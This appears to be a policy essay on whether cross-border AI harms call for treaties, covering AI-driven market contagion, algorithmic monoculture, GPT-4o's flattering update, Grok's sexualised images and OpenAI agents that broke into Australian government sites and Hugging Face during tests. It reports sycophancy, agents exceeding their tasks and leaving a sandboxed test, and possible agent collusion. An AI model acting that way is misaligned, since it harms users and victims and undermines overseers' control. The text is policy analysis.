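On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Officials called the cars unsafe and said the company had not at first shown them the footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the United States and recalled 950 cars.

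No foreign rule clearly resulted from the Cruise accident. A few weeks later, the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to withhold safety information about self-driving cars, but the official Law Commissions had already recommended such an offence in January 2022. Governments had also adopted a first binding UN regulation on automated lane keeping in 2020. The accident did affect people abroad when General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, which ended a plan to carry passengers in Tokyo.

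### How similar models spread a loss

Unlike a robotaxi, an investment fund can do damage in a country where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose there is one fund in country A and another in country B. Each has 100 in equity (its investors' money) and 400 in loans, so its assets are 500, or five times its equity. This ratio is its *leverage*. Both funds follow similar AI models, which put half the assets into each country's shares and keep leverage at five.

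Bad news in country A then takes 8 percent off share prices there, while prices in B stay the same. Each fund's shares in A fall from 250 to 230, so its total assets fall by 4 percent, to 480. It still owes 400, which leaves investors with 80 in equity, 20 percent less than before, and raises leverage from five to six. To return to five, the fund has to cut its assets to 400 by selling 80 in shares and using the money to repay loans.

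It must also return to equal holdings of 200 in each country, so it sells 30 in A and 50 in B. Together the two funds sell 60 in A and 100 in B. If every 50 of sales lowers prices by 1 percent, shares fall another 1.2 percent in A and 2 percent in B. Prices therefore fall more in B in this round, even though B had no bad news.

These falls cost each fund another 6.4, so it has to sell 25.6 more. A fund that wants to return to leverage *L* must sell (*L* − 1) times what it has lost, which is four times the loss at a leverage of five but only the amount of the loss at a leverage of two. Here the second round of sales is about a third of the first, so the process dies out. But if every 10 of sales lowered prices by 1 percent, each fund would have to sell 128 in the second round, more than in the first.

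Human managers with the same holdings and debts would have to sell too, but AI could make such a sell-off more likely if many funds rely on a few similar models, and faster if agents trade without waiting for a person. Neither model in the example malfunctions. Similarly, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's warning that AI agents could speed up movements of money between institutions even while each agent works as intended.

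Country B could halt trading in its own shares. But if lenders insist on repayment, each fund would then have to sell all 80 in country A, where prices would fall a further 3.2 percent instead of 1.2 percent. B can therefore protect its own market for a while at A's expense. It could also limit the leverage of the fund on its own territory, but not of the fund in A. If B kept foreign investors out altogether, it would lose their investment in good years as well as bad.

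Tran classifies sudden financial crises as complex risks that need a rapid response. Tran expects them to give each government a strong incentive to act alone, though the harm from uncoordinated action can also push governments to cooperate. Governments have done both in earlier crises.

### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. The business day was over in Germany but had hours left in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in German marks and were waiting for dollars in return. A bank that had paid marks worth $10 million, for example, did not get its dollars and could only make a claim in the bankruptcy. According to *The Basel Committee, Basel I and Basel II* (2007), the closure gave rise to the term "Herstatt risk" for such settlement losses. The United States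 could hardly have kept these losses from reaching its banks without stopping them from trading currencies with German ones.

At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of wealthy economies, set up a committee of banking supervisors. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee in Basel, recounts this in its *History of the Basel Committee*. In 1975 the committee agreed how home and host countries should share responsibility for a bank's foreign branches, so that no bank would escape supervision.

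The committee's best-known standard, issued in 1988, called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Capital absorbs losses, as the funds' equity does in the example. Herstatt's failure helps explain why the committee was created, but the 1988 rule owed more to the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s and to complaints that banks from countries with lax rules had an unfair advantage.

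The Basel banking standards are not a treaty. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance* points out that the committee's decisions have no legal force and that even its charter is not a treaty. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, describes putting the standards into national law as a voluntary commitment. Yet the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports that virtually all countries with internationally active banks introduced the 1988 standard.

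Governments had their own reasons to adopt the Basel capital accord. Better-capitalised banks protect a country's own depositors, and a bank loses less business by holding more capital if its foreign rivals must do the same. Under standards the Basel Committee agreed in 1992, a country can also refuse entry to banks whose home supervision is too weak. Since 2012, members have reviewed one another's rules. In 2014 reviewers judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty.

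Herstatt is therefore a strong counterexample to the strict spillover claim. Its failure did serious damage abroad, yet more than fifty years later there is no treaty on bank capital or currency settlement. The Basel standards don't replace a treaty, because they bind banks only once they are in national law, and a government that leaves them out breaks no international law. The danger that Herstatt exposed took longer to fix. In 2002, 28 years after banks had lost their dollars, a company owned by large banks began settling both sides of a currency trade at once.

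Other financial spillovers have led to a treaty. In 1944 governments agreed on the treaty that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), partly to prevent a repeat of the 1930s, when countries had devalued their currencies at one another's expense. A promise not to devalue was useful because governments decide whether to devalue, whereas no government had decided that Herstatt should fail.

### The flash crash

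On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered much of the loss almost as quickly. American regulators found that an investment company had started a program to sell about $4.1 billion in futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster.

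A five-second automatic pause ended the fall in the futures market, but many individual shares kept falling because the stock exchanges had no common pause. In June 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved five-minute halts across all American exchanges for large companies whose shares moved by 10 percent within five minutes. Canadian shares had fallen too, and Canada introduced similar halts in 2012. A 2014 EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of market regulators, issued non-binding recommendations in 2011.

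Part of the cause was in Britain. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Britain extradited him under an existing treaty and he pleaded guilty, though researchers disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Governments still relied mainly on national and regional rules, because trading halts are easy to impose and each market gets most of the benefit of its own. The damage was also brief, so the flash crash is weaker evidence than Herstatt against the spillover claim.

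### Forced selling and AI traders

Central banks observed forced selling by leveraged funds in 2026 but did not attribute it to AI traders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes hedge funds using similar strategies and relatively high leverage in many countries' government bond markets. Information from market participants suggests the funds' sales helped push up French borrowing costs. Effects on other markets, including Britain's, were limited.

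AI played a part in the market falls of July 2026 as an investment. Shares in AI companies dropped, and investors with stretched positions worsened the fall by selling. The Bank of England saw "no spillover to core markets", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. The IMF gives the example of the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had made large AI investments with borrowed money. Losses in July brought demands for more collateral and forced it to sell, the Swedish news site Realtid reports.

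The IMF's larger warning, that the effects of a fall in AI investments "could be global", is still a projection (*IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, The Business Times). Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe 14 deals since 2023 in which investors put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into AI in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. Trouble at one company could therefore reduce the expected income of others.

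Warnings about AI trading agents are also projections. In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said such agents could amplify market swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

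The same committee thinks agents have had only limited use so far in the most important financial functions. In a survey of British financial firms, 80 percent of those that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, but only 2 percent had given any agent broad autonomy. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is now studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets.

Regulators may not notice such a problem early. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that, in an FSB survey, many of these authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI risks. The FSB (2025) also examined financial firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers, which could make the firms' systems fail or react in the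 same way.

In October 2026 the FSB issued twelve practices for financial firms that use AI, including deciding in advance when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Requiring approval should help when an agent exceeds its instructions, but it would do little in the two-fund example, where a manager who had to repay 80 in loans would approve the sale. The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that worked only in London could push sales into other markets, as a trading halt in country B would.

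Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wants countries, including China, to cooperate on testing new models because "AI does not stop at the borders". Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report no call from him for a treaty. In September he had written that a formal framework might emerge in time but that regulation was not the right place to start. The FSB's practices are voluntary, like the Basel standards, but its members agreed on them before AI traders had caused a crisis.

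## Does one AI model that fails worldwide call for a treaty?

In the example of the two funds, trading spread a loss from one country to another. Common-mode harm, like that of thalidomide, can occur without such a link.

Suppose ten countries each rely on an AI system in their hospitals, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault in any year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten countries use the same model, that chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of national failures is 0.1 a year in both cases.

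| | Ten unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one country has a failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two do | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Countries that share a model have fewer bad years, but each is much worse. If one country's system fails, its neighbours can take some of its patients or lend it staff, and its hospitals can switch to a rival company's model. If ten countries need to switch on the same day, the rival may not have enough computing power for them all, and no neighbour has staff to spare.

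Insurance also works less well when countries share a model. Suppose a failure costs a country 100, and the ten countries set up a joint fund of 100. With unrelated systems, the fund could pay every claim in full in 99.6 percent of years. With a shared model, a fault would lead to claims of 1,000 in total, and each country would get 10. To be fully covered, each would have to save 100 itself, so they would gain nothing by pooling. They could still buy cover from an insurer that also covers many unrelated risks.

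A country that chose a less popular model could help the others when the popular one failed, but it alone would bear the disadvantage of using a model it liked less. The benefit to the others is an externality, although no damage crosses a border. All ten countries might therefore choose the same model even if a mixture would leave them better off.

### What a shared algorithm can do

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can do harm even when the algorithm works normally. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking of candidates.

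For example, suppose only one of three candidates is good. Each firm's recruiters rank her first half the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. When either is wrong, she is equally likely to come second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her in the top two, which is 80 percent of the time. If both use recruiters, one of them hires her about 81 percent of the time, because the second firm to choose makes its own independent ranking of the remaining candidates. But each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both choose it.

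The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can get in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The effect also depends on firms competing for the same people, which hospitals are not doing when they choose dosing software.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies *outcome homogenization*, in which a person gets a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper's measure divides how often this happens by how often it would happen by chance. If two lenders' models each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, then by chance both would wrongly reject the same 1 percent. If both actually wrongly reject the same 4 percent, the measure is 4.

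Researchers used German credit records and US census data to train groups of models, either on the same people's records or on different people's records from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often, but their error rates barely changed, so a regulator who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks. In tests on photographs of faces, these systems failed on the same people less often than systems trained from scratch.

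### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A country that buys its AI model from a different company may still get some of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of these cases, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another public leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

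The same study had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. It then simulated a market of 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any employer, compared with about 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the work.

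Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, since hard questions make unrelated models fail together. Two later studies try to account for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares each pair of models with a baseline estimated from all the other models, which also tend to choose tempting wrong answers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far ten models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. In one cluster of models, the scores had an average correlation of 0.90, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation was still 0.84 after controlling for the models' average deviation on each question.

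A similar result for forecasting is weaker evidence than it appears. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

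Copies of one model don't always fail together, because answers vary from run to run. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. A group of *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* is equivalent to *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] independent forecasters, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4.

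All these studies measure answers to test questions, so we can't use them to estimate how likely ten countries' hospitals are to fail together. But even a small shared risk makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose the ten countries use ten different models, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and a tenth of that risk comes from a weakness that all ten share. The chance that all fail in the same year is then about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ if the failures were independent. Buying from different companies still protects against one company's bad update, but much less against mistakes that models learned from the same data.

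### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised absurd business ideas and encouraged someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

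OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

No regulator ordered the withdrawal, and few could have acted in three days. OpenAI had its reputation to protect, and one change on its servers reached users everywhere. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the problem was solved. That August, the parents of a California teenager sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. He had died two weeks before the update, so withdrawing the update could not have removed the flaw they alleged.

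### Sexualised images from Grok

The response to Grok was slower and involved many governments. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked the chatbot to alter photographs of real people, and it produced images of them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images, plus about 20,000 of children (Eunews, 2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Legal definitions differ, though, and Australia's regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the threshold in Australian law.

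The table, drawn mainly from Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), shows what governments did by mid-February 2026.

| Government | Action |
|---|---|
| India | On 2 January, told X to take the images down and report back within 72 hours |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok the same weekend; had restored it by 23 January, after X added safeguards |
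| Philippines | Blocked Grok; agreed to restore it after the developer promised to remove image-manipulation tools |
| Brazil | On 20 January, gave the developer 30 days to stop the images |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its Grok records until the end of 2026; opened an investigation on 26 January |
| France | Prosecutors raided X's Paris office on 3 February and summoned Elon Musk for questioning |
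| Spain | Ordered prosecutors to investigate X, Meta and TikTok |
| Ireland | Opened a data protection investigation on 17 February |
| Britain, Australia, Japan, Canada | Opened or widened investigations |
| California | Demanded answers from the developer |

Grok's developer, xAI, first limited image editing to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had restricted editing further and had blocked users from making images of people in revealing clothing in "jurisdictions where it's illegal", but it did not name those jurisdictions. According to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. In October 2026 xAI stopped users in Britain from making or viewing pornographic content with the separate Grok chatbot.

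Some governments also changed the law. In February 2026 Britain brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed the year before. The EU went further and banned AI systems that make such images. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the changes to the AI Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include the ban. The European Parliament announced in mid-January that it would seek one, both it and the member governments added a ban to their proposals in March, and the law passed in July.

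Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also covers general image systems if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The regulation does not name Grok, but the timing and Parliament's announcement leave little doubt that the affair prompted the ban. The ban passed quickly partly because the EU was already amending the Act.

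The ban had a weak start. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still available in the EU on the first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia were fifteen months late in appointing the required regulators. But The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps.

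### What states can do alone

The Grok case supports the view that harm from one model failing in many countries at once does not call for a treaty. Indonesia did not need American consent to block the chatbot, and the EU wrote a binding rule in less than a year. Belgium was slow to appoint a regulator, but a treaty would not have sped that up.

States can also prepare for simultaneous failures under their own law. A health ministry can require hospitals to keep a working alternative to the AI model and practise using it. Companies could first release updates to a small share of users in every country at once, which would avoid the argument the CrowdStrike outage raised over which country's machines go first. A voluntary standard may be enough for this, because companies also gain by catching a bad update early.

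But blocking Grok in Indonesia could not stop someone in another country from using it to make a sexual image of an Indonesian woman and posting it on X. Criminal law fits this cross-border spillover better than product rules, because police need help from the country where the image's creator lives. The new UN cybercrime convention will require members to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. However, it defines such an image as a private recording, which fits real photographs better than AI-generated ones.

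### States with small markets

Malaysia got new safeguards within two weeks of blocking Grok, but Grok's developer was also under pressure from the EU, Britain and California. It is unclear what Malaysia would have achieved alone. The developer limited some safeguards to countries that demanded them, so small countries without the leverage to demand them may have received less protection.

Several small states could bargain together, or agree to admit only models that have passed a larger regulator's tests. Regional law or an agreement between a few governments would be enough for either, and the developer's home state would not have to join.

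Such states also have a stake in what larger markets let companies export. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, points out that companies can still export AI systems that are banned in the EU. The EU could close that gap in its own law. If it doesn't, it could warn importing countries about its bans, as under ILO Convention 174.

### Who has the fault data?

Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that a new training signal had made GPT-4o flatter people. When Ofcom (2026) investigated X over Grok, it had to use its legal powers to obtain information, and nine months later it was still deciding whether X had broken the law. Sometimes even the company has not collected the information. Vergnolle reports that X's risk assessments for the EU never covered Grok.

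The European Commission can demand documents from an AI company and inspect its premises. Most governments have no comparable access to foreign developers. Oweke argues that these governments most need accountability when they start using a system, often with little insight into how its developer built it.

A duty to report faults to every country where a model is on sale would help. Governments of large markets can impose that duty on their own, while small states could get the same reports through voluntary sharing, which regulators already use for suspected drug reactions. Sharing confidential company records requires firmer rules. The AI Act allows European authorities to share them with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A network of such arrangements would be much easier to agree on than a general treaty on AI safety.

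### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw its update, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. How much this matters depends on what people want from the model. A hospital that learns its dosing model is faulty will want to replace it, so a quick warning solves most of the problem. But someone who downloaded a model to make fake nude images of classmates won't want a safer version.

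The EU ban makes some allowance for this. If people get round a model's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures, but these need only be reasonable for the way it released the model, and the ban gives "open-source releases" as an example. The developer of a published model may be able to do very little by then, so an effective duty has to apply before release.

One state cannot require developers everywhere to test their models before release. If nine countries require these tests and a developer in a tenth publishes an untested model's weights, people in all ten can download the model. This is a weakest-link problem, and a binding agreement on testing fits it better than separate national laws. The agreement would have to include the United States and China.

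Restricting open models would also have a drawback, because they make small states less dependent on foreign companies. A treaty should therefore cover only models that could help users do grave harm to others, and leave ordinary product faults to national regulators. Even then, it could cover only future releases, since copies of models already published would remain in use.

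## What did states do after AI agents entered foreign systems in 2026?

Governments could block Grok or make its developer change it because the chatbot was available in their countries. Australia had no product to block in June 2026, when an agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into a government website.

### Three intrusions

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used only for training and evaluation, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance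 scheme.

According to emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, the break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Europe and America. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, which is probably an error.

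The agent copied unpublished statistics and internal files, and left a small test file on the server. The statistics were totals for groups of people, and neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that the agent had reached personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor. Sources disagree on how many other government systems OpenAI's agents entered. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports at least four, including Medicare, while Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports three.

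Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and reported it four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government added more than a week to a delay that was already almost twelve weeks long. Richard Marles, the defence minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

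OpenAI reported a second Australian intrusion much faster than the first, though no law had changed between the two notices. An agent had entered a research database belonging to the New South Wales crime statistics office, and the company told the state government within 48 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that this was possible because staff now monitor models in real time and receive an alarm if one uses the internet in an unexpected way.

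The largest intrusion of the year mostly involved the United States. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies have their headquarters in the United States, though Hugging Face has users worldwide. The test was supposed to stay inside a closed environment, and nobody had told the agents to attack a real company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

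| | Medicare portal | New South Wales database | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One OpenAI agent on a research task | An OpenAI agent | About 700 OpenAI agents in a hacking test |
| Place of damage | Australia | Australia | Mainly the United States |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, after almost two months | OpenAI | Hugging Face, within days |
| When the other side learned | Just over four weeks after detection | Within 48 hours | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack |

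In both Australian cases, the government depended on the company to search its own records and report what it found. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the committee that after the Hugging Face attack, the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Australia has no independent way to check that result.

### Attacks that people ordered

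Agents that break in without instructions are a small part of Australia's computer security problem. The Australian Signals Directorate, which defends government networks, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 percent more than the year before. It said hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Hackers and state-backed groups also use AI to find weaknesses faster.

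These campaigns need a different response, because a government that orders an attack does not want to report it and Australia cannot fine that government. OpenAI did not want its agent on the Medicare server and could lose Australian customers, so a law requiring it to report intrusions has some chance of working.

Mixing the two kinds of attack would also distort a count of responses. On 22 June, ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) announced a joint warning that AI was increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats. The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which share intelligence. Not even OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion by then, so the statement was not a response to it, although it came three days later and looks like one.

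### Australia's rapid review

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and, the same day, ordered a review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* required the review to assess whether Australia's laws, government structures and information-sharing arrangements were adequate for an incident involving AI. The review was to cover reporting duties, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government networks.

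The government published 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later, and accepted all of them. It kept the report itself secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations match what the review found. Albanese suggested the secrecy was for national security reasons.

Several recommendations are weaker than the headlines about them. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia "will require" companies to report breaches. Ministers did promise this, but Recommendation 3 is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, covering both cyber incidents and other behaviour the developer did not intend. It sets no reporting deadline for companies and no start date for the rule.

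Recommendation 4 addresses companies' fear that a report will be used against them. It suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near-misses, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that follows such incidents. The model is Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that victims of cyber attacks give them. Without some protection, a company that finds an old intrusion in its logs may choose not to report it, since the victim may never notice. But too much protection would let a careless company avoid a penalty by reporting promptly.

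Recommendation 8 is that officials consider two changes to criminal law. The government could attach criminal penalties to extreme breaches of the new AI rules. It could also create a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from engaging in harmful conduct. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in, a requirement that is the main obstacle under the cybercrime conventions. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable for a technology whose safeguards change every few months. The offence as described applies to developers, so it might not cover a firm that carelessly runs someone else's model.

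Other recommendations address the government's own weaknesses through AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems reachable from the internet. Agencies must also report by the end of 2026 on how AI might affect the dangers covered by national crisis plans. These measures would help against foreign hackers as much as against stray AI agents.

Ministers also announced a regulator that could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubted that fines would be enough for companies this rich and wanted executives to be criminally liable. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

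### How much of this the intrusion caused

Australia had already changed course on AI law before it heard about the Medicare breach. In December 2025, its national AI plan dropped proposed mandatory rules for high-risk systems and relied on existing law instead. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the plan gave the AI Safety Institute A$30 million but no legal powers. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised legal standards for AI and data centres within a year, AAP reported. By late August, two weeks before OpenAI's email about the breach arrived, he and the state and territory leaders had agreed that parliament would pass national AI laws early in 2027, according to the transcript of his *Press conference*.

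So the breach cannot have caused the decision to legislate. The leaders' August summary focused on energy, water and the location of data centres. After September, ministers talked much more about reporting, independent testing and criminal liability, so the breach probably changed what the law will contain. The Budapest Convention was similar in that a vivid incident came after drafting had begun, but here the incident seems to have affected the substance of the law as well as its urgency.

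A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties, set up in August, sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to show new models to security agencies early, as a condition of training them in Australia.

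That condition is an attempt to use AI companies' need for data centre sites as leverage. But the review also urged the government to encourage leading AI companies to set up research and training in Australia. A country competing for these investments has to be careful how much it demands in return.

### Whether anyone broke the law

Head Topics reports that the agent accessed the data without breaking any current law, but the evidence for this is thin. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that the access was legal. The victim, a government agency, could presumably have made a report. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly. Several Australian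 experts had called for a prosecution.

The law on reporting intrusions was clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they could choose whether to tell a victim, and that they would welcome a law requiring it. OpenAI waited four weeks to report the intrusion after finding it, which was therefore probably legal in Australia, though it was poorly received there.

A definition of what companies must report could still leave gaps. The institute LawAI applied a statutory definition of an incident to a case in which agents attacked a real target during an evaluation. Part of the definition depended on deception, which LawAI called "notoriously hard to define", and the agents may simply have used every means available to complete the task. Australia could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, whatever the agent was doing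 at the time.

Australia would have struggled to show that the United States had breached its duty of due diligence, which depends on what a state knew or should have known. The Medicare intrusion in June came about three weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the American government had no comparable public case to learn from. That defence would be weaker for an intrusion in 2027. The damage might also have been too slight, since a few copied tables of health statistics may not count as significant harm.

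### What Australia asked of others

Albanese told OpenAI's Altman of his "extreme concern", and his government's statement called the company's disclosure inadequate. None of the main measures he announced on 10 November needs another government's consent, and the recommendations described in the press are all domestic. He presented Australia as a "first mover" rather than a country waiting for international rules.

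The review's terms of reference do mention Australia's part in "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". This aim is modest but useful. If Australia asks for a report within two days and the EU asks for different information within fifteen, a company will spend the first days after an intrusion on paperwork. States could agree on a common form without a treaty.

On 24 November Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, presented an updated foreign policy that listed AI among the main challenges, alongside the rivalry between the United States and China. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) names the Medicare breach as one reason for the change. But it quotes her on foreign governments using AI to interfere in politics, which is a directed campaign and would call for quite different rules from those for the breach.

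### Responses elsewhere

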